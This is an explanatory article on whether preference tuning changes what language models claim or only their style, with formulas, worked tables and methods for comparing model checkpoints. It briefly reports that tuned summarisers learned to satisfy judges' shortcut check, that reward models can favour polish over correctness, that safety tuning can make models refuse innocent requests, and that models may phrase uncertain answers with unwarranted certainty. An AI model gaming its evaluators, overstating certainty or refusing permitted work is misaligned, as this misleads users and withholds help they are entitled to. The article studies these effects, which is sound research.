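# Does preference tuning change what language models assert, or only how they phrase it?

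## How preference tuning works

Preference tuning is a stage in training an AI assistant. People or other language models compare answers to the same prompt, and developers then adjust the assistant's model to give more answers like the preferred ones. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic, Meta and others have used versions of the method. Developers and researchers disagree about what it does. It might change the claims a model makes, how firmly it makes them and how often it gives each answer. Another common view is that it is "just style" and leaves the claims roughly unchanged. Judging between these views requires knowing how the method works, most of which can be illustrated with the question "Who was president of the United States in 2006?"

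### From continuing a text to answering a question

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, explains that a user who asks such a model who held an office is really asking which words are likely to come next, given how people write. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, wrote after the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly began with George W. Bush, but went on to the governor of Florida, then to John McCain, an executive order on faith-based organizations, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009.

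Lambert compares this with the reply of Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI: Bush was president in 2006 and served two terms, from January 20, 2001 to January 20, 2009. Both replies make the same claim about 2006. The assistant's reply omits the governor and the gambling law and adds the dates of the two terms, so the content differs as well as the style. But Tülu 3 had already gone through several kinds of training, and comparing the two replies cannot show which kind caused which change.

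The usual next step after the base model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of prompts and answers, with special markers to show whose turn it is. Developers normally score the model's predictions only on the answer's tokens, so that it learns only to produce answers. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web, whereas a model after SFT answers that the capital is Paris. Example answers contain claims as well as a format, so SFT could change either the model's claims or its format before any judge has compared answers.

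SFT gives the model one answer to copy for each prompt and no information about which other answers would be worse. Comparisons supply that.

### What the judges compare

Later work followed the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking was split into pairs of answers, giving six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

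Suppose a contractor ranks three answers to the 2006 question: the bare name "George W. Bush", a full sentence with the same name and the dates of his terms, and a fluent paragraph naming Bill Clinton. A contractor who knows the answer will put Clinton last and order the other two by taste. One who doesn't know, and doesn't check, might well put the fluent paragraph first. The data record only the order, not whether the contractor based it on what the answers claimed or how they were worded.

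The instructions given to judges also affect which answers they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Under the evaluation guidelines, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer rejects the premise, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading. Even with training and written guidance, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Some of their judgments reflect preferences unrelated to accuracy or polish, such as a dislike of answers that admit uncertainty.

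### From comparisons to a score

Nobody can pay contractors to rank every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is typically a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a score instead of a prediction of the next token. The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula:

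P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and the left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. With equal scores the probability is 50%, with a gap of 1 it is about 73%, and with a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' recorded preferences as probable as possible.

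Reward models predict people's preferences only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the judgments of four fifths of their contractors and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted the answer that the held-out contractors preferred 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose judgments were used in training.

### From the score to the model's answers

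In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model now writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. Score alone would be a poor target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the way to get the highest average score is to give the single best-scoring answer every time, and that this would hold even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. So developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training tries to maximize

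E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The model being trained is π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The starting model, usually the one produced by SFT, is π_ref. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the answers that π gives. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty for moving, so a large β keeps π close to π_ref.

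This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The asterisk marks the best possible model under the objective, and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by a constant, Z(x), for each prompt makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof divides the objective by β and regroups it into log Z(x) minus the divergence between π and the distribution on the right. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π equals that distribution. Real training only approximates this solution, which Korbak and colleagues read as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence.

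Tuning multiplies the probability of each whole answer the starting model might give by a factor that grows with the answer's score. An answer that was very rare at the start needs a very high score to become common. The formula has no separate terms for what an answer claims and how it is phrased, so whether tuning changes claims, phrasing or both depends on which of them affect the score.

Suppose the starting model names Bush in 70% of its answers and Clinton in 30%. In each group, a fifth of the answers are "polished", meaning well phrased and neatly laid out, and the rest are plain. With β set to 1, giving the favoured answers 1.39 more points than the others multiplies their relative weight by four.

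| Answer | Starting model | Reward for polish only | Reward for naming Bush only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, plain | 56% | 35% | 72% |
| Bush, polished | 14% | 35% | 18% |
| Clinton, plain | 24% | 15% | 8% |
| Clinton, polished | 6% | 15% | 2% |

The same formula, applied at the same strength, can change only the wording of answers or only their claims, depending on what is rewarded. Rewarding polish raises the share of polished answers from a fifth to half and leaves the share naming Bush at 70%. Rewarding the correct name, Bush, raises the share naming him from 70% to 90% and leaves the share of polished answers at a fifth.

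The separation is this clean because polish and accuracy were unrelated in the starting model. Suppose instead that half of the Clinton answers are polished but only one in seven Bush answers are. Rewarding polish alone now cuts the share of Bush answers from 70% to 57%. A score based only on style can still change which claims the model makes if some claims tend to come in the favoured style.

### Tuning without a separate reward model

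Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same solution by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around, so that the score appears as a function of the two models:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. The resulting formula for the judges' preferences contains only the tuned model and the starting model, so developers can fit the tuned model directly to the comparisons. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order.

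DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but it has the same ambiguity. When the better answer in a pair is both truer and tidier, training pushes the model towards both qualities. Lambert also notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, the rejected one further, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to answers that weren't in any of the comparisons. If so, what a model asserts after DPO may partly be something no judge evaluated.

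### What reward models respond to

Researchers can test directly whether a reward model favors presentation over correctness. The benchmark RM-Bench starts with pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer and, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), puts each answer into three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the hard pairings, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that judges by presentation will pick it. According to *RightDiff* (2026), the benchmark is meant to expose reward models that overlook small errors of content and those that give credit for polish.

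There is evidence that reward models respond to both style and substance. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a paper on flaws in reward models, found that scores vary slightly with how typical an answer is of one particular language model rather than others. This kind of style is associated with about 1% of the variation in score rankings on average and 4 to 16% for individual models. In an experiment reported in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model rewrote every answer in a benchmark with new vocabulary and syntax but the same meaning, and the reward models' preferences persisted. That benchmark tests whether answers meet a particular user's needs, so its pairs differ in substance by design, and the result doesn't show what a reward model does when the wrong answer has the more appealing style.

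An early study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), shows how much the outcome depends on what judges attend to. The researchers used the same method for two tasks. In the first, judges picked story continuations for positive sentiment or vivid description, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. About 5,000 comparisons were enough. In the second, which used 60,000 comparisons, judges picked summaries and were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. The tuned models became what the researchers call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Copying is an easy way to be accurate. It may also have been rewarded because some judges looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy, in which case the models had partly learned to satisfy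 that check.

### The rest of post-training

Preference tuning is one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do after the base model is trained. Safety tuning differs from preference tuning mainly in its aim, which is to teach a model to decline or soften answers that its developers consider harmful or sensitive. It can use example refusals in SFT, or comparisons in which judges favour the more careful answer. Ouyang and colleagues discussed training models to refuse and noted the risk that a model would over-generalize and refuse innocent requests too.

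Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the judge with a test, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The score then depends on the result, however it is phrased. The 2006 question could be scored this way, since a program can look for the name Bush, but a request for advice on a difficult conversation could not. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and then roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Other developers order the stages differently. DeepSeek's R1 had a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then more SFT, then a last round that mixed checkable and preference rewards. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and then teach a single model to imitate them all.

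"RLHF" strictly means reinforcement learning on a reward that comes from human judgments, but many people use it for all of post-training. Lambert traces this habit to early 2023, when ChatGPT had just made RLHF famous and most interest in post-training was in RLHF. A study that attributes the difference between a base model and a finished assistant to "RLHF" in this loose sense has measured the combined effect of SFT, preference tuning, safety tuning and perhaps training on checkable rewards. Only a comparison of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved before and after one stage, can isolate the effect of preference tuning.

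### Why it matters whether claims change

Rafailov and colleagues give an example of what tuning should achieve. If half of all people believe some misconception, a model should be aware of it but should not assert it in half of its answers. Achieving this requires changing what the model asserts, not just its tone. Shanahan imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A base model completing "Boris Frump is a" might produce lavish praise or a crude insult with equal probability. After tuning by judges instructed to favour neutrality, it might produce "a well-known politician", which is a different claim from either rather than a politer version of one.

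If preference tuning changes what a model claims, it can reduce or worsen the errors and slants in what assistants tell people. Judges who check facts could train a model to stop repeating a falsehood that its base version repeats, while judges who reward whatever sounds good could train it to assert a new one. If tuning changes only wording, those errors and slants come from other stages of training, and the judges can't affect them.

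## What counts as a change in what is asserted

Replacing "George W. Bush" with "Bill Clinton" in an answer about 2006 changes the claim, but putting the same name in bold does not. Much of what people notice in tuned assistants falls between these two cases, such as adding "I believe", attributing a claim to experts, leaving out a qualification or declining to answer. Whether these changes are "just style" depends partly on the definition of style, and philosophers of language drew most of the useful distinctions long before language models existed.

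They had human speakers in mind, who have beliefs, whereas Shanahan denies that a bare language model has any. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a fallacy to conclude that a model trained to predict the next token does nothing else. Here "assert" means only that an answer presents a claim to its reader as true, which leaves open whether the model believes it.

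### Content, commitment, coverage and wording

Gottlob Frege and C. S. Peirce separated a proposition from what a speaker does with it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains. The proposition that a drug works stays the same whether a person affirms it, denies it, doubts it or asks about it. A speaker can also express a proposition without asserting it. Someone who says "If the drug works, the trial will show it" has not asserted that the drug works. An answer's content is the set of claims it puts forward as true, so searching for the phrase "the drug works" does not reliably show whether an answer makes that claim.

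Commitment is how firmly the answer asserts those claims. In one family of theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asserting something makes the speaker responsible for giving grounds or withdrawing the claim when others ask how they know. "Probably" and "I think" reduce this responsibility, while "surely" increases it. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) compare "Jane left the party" with "Jane left the party, I think". Both sentences present the same proposition, but the speaker takes less responsibility for it in the second. They also give a pattern that works as a rough test for hedges. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" is acceptable, whereas "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds close to a contradiction.

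Not every qualifier changes what is asserted. "Frankly, Jane left the party" commits the speaker as fully as "Jane left the party". Some cautious-sounding phrases also leave commitment unchanged. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, which tie a claim to some evidence, from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds like doubt. Calling a question complex and then answering it flatly would be an example of performed hesitancy.

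A hedge changes the speaker's commitment to a claim, not just the wording, because it affects what a listener may reasonably do with the claim. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a hedge changes which attitude the listener is warranted in forming. A patient who hears "the drug works" can plan on it, while one who hears "I think the drug works" has a reason to check.

Coverage is about which relevant claims an answer includes. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the classic example of how an omission can convey a message. A teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job in a letter that praises only his English and his regular attendance. Everything in the letter may be true, but its reader will conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because otherwise the teacher would have said something good about his philosophy. Grice called a message that a speaker conveys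 without saying it an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* notes that a speaker can usually cancel one. If the teacher had added "and he is a gifted philosopher", the letter would no longer have implied that the student was bad at philosophy, and it would not have contradicted itself. Because implicatures depend so much on the situation, it is safer to count only what an answer says as content, and to note separately what it implies.

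Wording is whatever remains: vocabulary, grammar, tone, order and format, when they don't affect content, commitment or coverage. Showing that a change is only in wording therefore requires checking the other three. Wording can also imply things that aren't stated. Grice imagines a reviewer who, instead of writing "Miss X sang", writes that she produced a series of sounds corresponding closely to the score, which implies that the singing was dreadful.

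### The mutual-entailment test

A statement P entails a statement Q if Q is true in every possible situation in which P is true. Two answers have the same content if each entails the other, as "Bush was president in 2006" and "In 2006 the president was Bush" do. Researchers also automate this test by using a trained model to predict whether each answer entails the other.

Before applying the test, one has to use the question to expand a bare answer such as "George W. Bush" into a full statement. Longer answers contain many claims, and it helps to test them one at a time. An answer that names Bush and gives the dates of his two terms entails an answer that only names him, but not vice versa. A one-way result like this usually means that the longer answer covers more, so reporting only that "the content changed" would be misleading.

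One also has to decide which background facts to take for granted. Grice leaves open whether two people would be saying the same thing if, while Harold Wilson was British Prime Minister, one said "Harold Wilson is a great man" and the other said "The British Prime Minister is a great man." Strictly, neither statement entails the other, since somebody else could have been prime minister. But given that Wilson held the office, the statements are either both true or both false. For most questions put to an assistant, taking such facts for granted seems sensible, but the same standard has to apply to every answer in a comparison.

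Comparing entailments, even carefully, will miss some differences in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Ravel, a Spaniard, wrote Spanish-style music". Changing this to "Ravel was a Spaniard and wrote Spanish-style music" keeps the same entailments but changes the meaning. Because Ravel was French, the version with "and" is plainly false, while the original is improper but not clearly false. "7 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 4" also count as equivalent under strict entailment, because truths that hold in every possible situation all entail one another.

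The test is still a useful check on intuition. Bakhshi contrasts a cautious claim, that some studies suggest sleep deprivation may impair one kind of memory, with an inflated claim that it "without question" impairs attention and destroys the brain's ability to retain what it has learned in every domain. The two differ in content as well as commitment, since the cautious claim doesn't entail anything about attention or about every domain of cognition. Bakhshi nevertheless writes that readers of the inflated version are misled "not by the content but by the assertoric form". The rhetoric makes the change in content easy to overlook.

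### Variants of "The drug works"

If a user asks whether a drug works, and one checkpoint of a model answers "The drug works" while another answers "Yes, this medication is effective", only the wording has changed. Other differences between answers are harder to classify.

"The drug may work" has two readings. On one, it makes a weaker claim than "The drug works", namely that it is possible that the drug works. "The drug works" entails this claim but isn't entailed by it, so the content has changed. On the other reading, the claim is still that the drug works, and "may" signals less commitment to it. Benton and van Elswyk use the word "probably" to show that the reading can depend on the surrounding conversation. If someone asks "Who probably left the party?", the reply "Jane probably left the party" is about what is probable, and a critic would object that it is improbable. If the question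 is "Who left the party?", the same reply is a hedged claim about Jane, and a critic would object that only Jack left. By analogy, "may" is most naturally a hedge when the user asked whether the drug works, and part of the content when the user asked whether there was any chance of its working. The entailment test can't settle which reading is right, because it is applied only to the sentences. Researchers comparing the same two answers will therefore find a change in content if they keep the hedges, and no change if they strip them out first.

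Taken literally, "Some experts say the drug works" differs in content from "The drug works". Neither entails the other, because experts can be wrong and a drug can work without any expert saying so. In conversation, though, people often use the first sentence to put forward the claim that the drug works, but with less commitment. van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows it, and that a hedge replaces this signal with a weaker one, which may concern somebody else's knowledge. Benton and van Elswyk count "reportedly" as a hedge for a similar reason. Read this way, the content is the same and the commitment is lower. The word "some" also suggests that other experts disagree, which the plain answer didn't, although the model could cancel this suggestion by adding "indeed, all of them do".

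"The drug works, but ask your doctor" still asserts at full strength that the drug works. The added words are an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so the entailment test applies only to the original claim, which passes. Frege held that "but" makes the same contribution to truth as "and" and merely indicates a contrast. Here the contrast suggests that the drug might not suit this user. Commitment may also fall a little, since the answer shifts some of the responsibility to a doctor, but the claim itself is not hedged. The effect depends largely on how often the model gives this advice. If it adds the phrase to every medical answer, users have no reason to read anything into it, and adding it is little more than a change in wording.

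Leaving out a claim is a different kind of change, one of coverage. Suppose the starting model answers "The drug works, but it often causes nausea", and the tuned model answers only "The drug works." Both assert that the drug works, with the same commitment, but the longer answer entails the shorter one and not the reverse. The omission may not matter to a user who asked only whether the drug works, but to one who asked whether to take it, it suggests that there is no side effect worth mentioning. Grice observed that a speaker who quietly gives less information than the conversation requires is liable to mislead. Checking whether each sentence is true would not detect this problem.

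A refusal, such as "I can't give medical advice", removes the claim about the drug. It would be odd to call this very low commitment, because there is no longer a claim to be committed to. Grice calls it opting out, and his example is a speaker who says "my lips are sealed". Under the entailment test, the refusal differs from "The drug works" in the same way that "The drug does not work" does, although a patient would learn very different things from the two replies. Any count of claims therefore needs a separate category for refusals. "I don't know" also needs its own category, because it describes the state of the evidence or the model's information rather than declining to answer.

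### One answer and many answers

Each of these comparisons is between two single answers. However, a language model can give different answers to the same question, and tuning acts on the probabilities of all of them. If claim A appears in 60% of a model's answers and claim B in the other 40%, two of its answers will disagree 48% of the time. One answer from before tuning and one from after can therefore differ in content even if tuning had no effect.

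In the exact solution to the tuning objective, preference tuning only changes the probabilities of answers that the starting model could already give. The tuned model may still make a different claim most of the time. Whether that counts as a change in what the model asserts depends partly on how "assert" is defined, but it matters to users which claim they are likely to get.

A model can also sound certain in every answer while its answers as a whole are divided, as when it flatly says "A" six times in ten and "B" four times in ten. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), which applies Harry Frankfurt's notion of "bullshit", or speech indifferent to truth, to language models, describes a related case. A model has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets exactly 35 right, but phrases each one as "The answer is X." Its confidence matches its accuracy, but its wording gives users no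 sign of the uncertainty.

Refusals can distort the distribution of answers. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If refusals replace half of the A answers and half of the B answers, A still accounts for 60% of the answers that make a claim. If they replace half of the A answers and none of the B answers, A's share drops to 43%, and B becomes the most common claim even though the model gives it no more often than before.

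### How a reward for style can change the majority claim

Suppose the starting model usually hedges when it says that a drug fails to help most patients (claim A) and usually speaks plainly when it says that the drug helps them (claim B). Judges who like direct answers give every plain answer a reward of 1 and every hedged answer a reward of 0, whichever claim it makes. With β again set to 1, tuning multiplies the weight of each plain answer by e, about 2.72, and does not change the weight of each hedged answer.

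Claim A then has a weight of 0.15 × 2.72 + 0.45, or about 0.86, and claim B has a weight of 0.30 × 2.72 + 0.10, or about 0.92. Dividing A's weight by the total gives its new share of the answers, about 48%, down from 60%. The table also shows the effect of the same reward when plain answers are equally common for both claims.

| Answer | B usually plain: before | B usually plain: after | Style unrelated to claim: before | Style unrelated to claim: after |
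|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 15% | 23% | 30% | 44% |
| A, hedged | 45% | 25% | 30% | 16% |
| B, plain | 30% | 46% | 20% | 29% |
| B, hedged | 10% | 6% | 20% | 11% |
| All A answers | 60% | 48% | 60% | 60% |

In the Bush and Clinton example, a reward for polish shrank a majority. Here a reward for plainness overturns one. The general rule is short. Let p_A be the share of A answers that are plain and p_B the share of B answers that are plain. Tuning multiplies the odds of A against B by

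[1 + p_A(e^(1/β) − 1)] / [1 + p_B(e^(1/β) − 1)]

With p_A at one quarter and p_B at three quarters, this factor is about 0.62, which lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.94. At any tuning strength, the factor equals 1 only if p_A and p_B are equal. If they differ, a smaller β means a larger shift. In this example, A loses its majority once β falls below about 1.18, and as β approaches zero, A's share approaches one third, its initial share of the plain answers.

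Strictly speaking, plain and hedged answers differ in commitment, although a developer who wants crisper replies might well call that difference style. The label doesn't affect the arithmetic, which was the same for polish, a matter purely of wording. So even if the judges rewarded only style, it doesn't follow that tuning changed only style. That would follow only if style and claim were unrelated in the starting model's answers, which someone would have to check for each question.

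Even a careful comparison can fail to show this effect. Claim A makes up a third of the plain answers and 82% of the hedged answers, both before and after tuning. A researcher who compares plain answers only with plain ones, and hedged only with hedged, will find no change in the claims, even though a user who asks the question is now more likely to get B.

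## How to separate a change of meaning from a change of style

To find out whether tuning changed a model's claims, researchers have to ask each checkpoint the same question many times and compare the sets of answers. Thousands of answers are too many to read, so researchers use automated methods to judge which ones say the same thing. All of these methods make mistakes, and some mistakes are more common with one checkpoint's text than another's, which can make the checkpoints' claims seem to differ when they don't.

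### Sorting answers into semantic classes

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a method that many later studies have adapted. They wanted to estimate how uncertain a model is about a question, but the method also works for comparing checkpoints. It has three steps: sample several answers, sort them into semantic classes (groups of differently worded answers that say the same thing), and compute the entropy of the classes:

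SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) · log p(c | x)

Here x is the question, p(c | x) is the total probability of all the answers in class c, and the sum runs over the classes. This quantity, the semantic entropy, is zero when all the answers fall into one class and rises as they spread more evenly over more classes. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 50%, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%. Counted as three separate strings, the answers have an entropy of 0.94 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Merging the two Paris answers into one class lowers it to 0.33 nats, which better reflects how little doubt there is about the answer.

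The sorting step uses the mutual-entailment test, which puts two answers in the same class only if a small language model, trained on labelled pairs of sentences, predicts that each entails the other. The model receives the question along with each answer, so it can match "Paris" with a full sentence that gives the same answer. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the model's classifications were correct 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

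The original formula needs the probability of each answer, which companies often don't reveal. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that counting the answers in each class works about as well. They used ten samples per question.

In a made-up example, a base model is asked ten times what year a bridge opened. It answers 1931 five times, 1932 three times and 1913 twice, so the semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats. After tuning, the model answers 1931 all ten times, in ten different wordings, so the semantic entropy is 0. If the base model's ten answers also had ten different wordings, the entropy of the exact strings would be ln 10, about 2.30 nats, for both models, and a researcher who measured only this entropy would find no change.

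Semantic entropy measures only how spread out the answers are. It would be 0 whether the tuned model's answers all named 1931, the base model's usual answer, 1913, its rarest, or 1940, which it never gave. In the first case tuning has removed the minority answers, while in the other two it has replaced the usual claim. Telling these cases apart requires sorting both checkpoints' answers into the same classes and comparing the share of each class. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the answer is true, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the method can't detect errors that a model makes consistently.

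### When similar sentences disagree

A measure of word overlap would match "The bridge opened to traffic in 1931" with "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932", which contradicts it, rather than with "It has carried traffic since 1931", which agrees with it. The first sentence shares six of eight distinct words with the second, but only two of eleven with the third. The entailment test should distinguish the two dates.

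Some researchers replace the entailment test with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) forms its classes this way. This is risky when answers differ only in a number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the size of the stake, such as 20% and 5%. The correct answer lay closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit numbers, the models did no better than guessing. The test excluded questions about dates, and picking the right side of a threshold is harder than detecting that two numbers differ. But years are four-digit numbers, so it would be unwise to rely on embeddings to separate 1931 from 1932.

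Entailment can also split answers that most people would group together. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in different classes and the model looked uncertain. If tuning taught a model always to give the full date, this method would find fewer classes, although the model had only become more precise.

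### How many samples are enough

An answer that a model gives 10% of the time will be missing from about 35% of ten-answer samples. Semantic entropy calculated from the counts in ten samples therefore tends to be too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* by comparing ten-sample estimates with estimates from 100 samples. They adapted a correction from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen exactly once to estimate how many remain unseen. If n answers fall into k classes, of which f₁ contain a single answer, one simple estimate of the true number of classes is kn / (n − f₁). For ten answers in classes of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the estimate is 40 / 8 = 5, so one class is probably still unseen.

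Ten samples are plenty for the bridge example, because if the tuned model still named 1931 only half the time, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of naming it in ten answers in a row. Ten are far too few for the drug example, in which a reward for plain answers cut the share of claim A from 60% to 48%. Reliably detecting that drop on a single question would take a few hundred answers from each checkpoint. Studies with few samples per question can still detect an average shift over many questions, but they can't identify the questions on which the majority claim changed.

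### Reducing answers to a short form

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group answers by meaning without comparing them in pairs. A strong language model reduces each answer to a short standard form, such as "Paris", and answers with the same form make up a class. The share of answers in the largest class is the tested model's "semantic confidence". In the bridge example, this would be 50% for the base model and 100% for the tuned one. They asked base and tuned models to answer in one word, in a full sentence or after step-by-step reasoning. Varying the style within each model is a useful control because it shows how much the class shares depend on style alone.

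Researchers can choose the standard form to suit the question. For example, reducing every answer to a year would put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in one class. But it would also discard the rest of the answer, so "1931", "probably 1931" and "1931, though the records disagree" would all become "1931". The method can therefore detect a change in the main claim but not in commitment or coverage, and it doesn't work for questions without a short answer, such as how to handle a difficult conversation.

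Sameness of meaning can be tested more strictly for computer programs than for ordinary assertions, because programs can be run. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) ran model-written programs on a fixed set of inputs and counted two programs as equivalent if all their outputs matched. This method needs no language model to judge meaning, although two programs it counts as equivalent may still differ on an untested input.

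### Splitting long answers into claims

Researchers split long answers into single claims before applying the entailment test. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They used questions rather than having the model rewrite each sentence and checking for agreement, because the new sentence might be about the person's family where the old one was about a profession.

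*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) used claim decomposition on a much larger scale, extracting 70 million claims from 1.7 million answers on 155 topics. A language model extracted the claims from three sentences at a time, and the researchers then grouped the claims by mutual entailment. Both steps lose information. The extraction prompt they chose missed about one claim in every four passages. Another prompt missed only about one in every 17, but the researchers rejected it because its claims were slightly less accurate renderings of the text. That prompt might be better for a study of coverage, where a claim missed in extraction can't be distinguished from one the model left out of its answer. In the grouping step, about 14% of the ungrouped claims they checked belonged in an existing group.

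Wright and colleagues report the exponential of the entropy, which can be read as an effective number of equally common claims. In the bridge example, it is 2.8 for the base model and 1 for the tuned model. They also argue that taking the same number of claims from two models is unfair, because a sample that captures nearly everything a repetitive model will say may miss much of what a varied model will say, making the gap look too small. They therefore estimate how complete each sample is and shrink the more complete ones until all are equally complete. They studied only models already tuned to follow instructions, so their findings about the diversity of claims don't isolate the effect of tuning, but the same procedure would work on any two checkpoints.

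Lists of claims also make omissions visible. If most answers before tuning warn that a drug often causes nausea and few do afterwards, the lists will show the drop.

### Rewriting the style and keeping the claims

Sorting answers shows what changed but not why. To find the cause, researchers can edit an answer's style, keep its claims the same, and check whether a reward model's score changes. They can also change a fact and keep the style the same. The RM-Bench benchmark combines both tests.

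The language models that do the rewriting rarely change only one thing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o, when asked to change a text's sentiment, nearly always corrected its typos as well. They therefore rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a negative film review with spelling mistakes scores 2, a positive rewrite scores 5, and a rewrite of that version back to negative scores 3. Both rewrites are correctly spelled, so the 2-point difference between them is the effect of sentiment. The original and the first rewrite differ by 3 points because the spelling changed too. This correction is valid if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of sentiment, but neither condition is guaranteed.

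Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, instead use fixed rules to edit formatting, verbosity and tone. For mathematics and code, they discard edits that do not preserve key elements such as numbers. They acknowledge that the edits may still occasionally alter useful information. It would be sensible to also run the entailment test on each original and its rewrite.

Guesses about what a reward model responds to need to be tested with such experiments. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They then added the supposedly rewarded feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The score both rose after the addition and fell after the removal for only 35% to 38% of the explanations, depending on the reward model.

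These experiments measure only scores, and measuring the effect on a model's answers requires training a model. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 519 prompts paired either with raw answers from the same model or with short, less formal rewrites of those answers. The rest of the training was identical. Han then asked ambiguous social questions for which the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Models trained on the rewrites picked a definite answer 0.82 percentage points more often than the starting model, and models trained on the raw answers did so 1.53 points less often. The style of the training answers therefore made a difference of about 2.3 points. Comparing the models trained on rewrites only with the starting model would have shown about a third of that difference.

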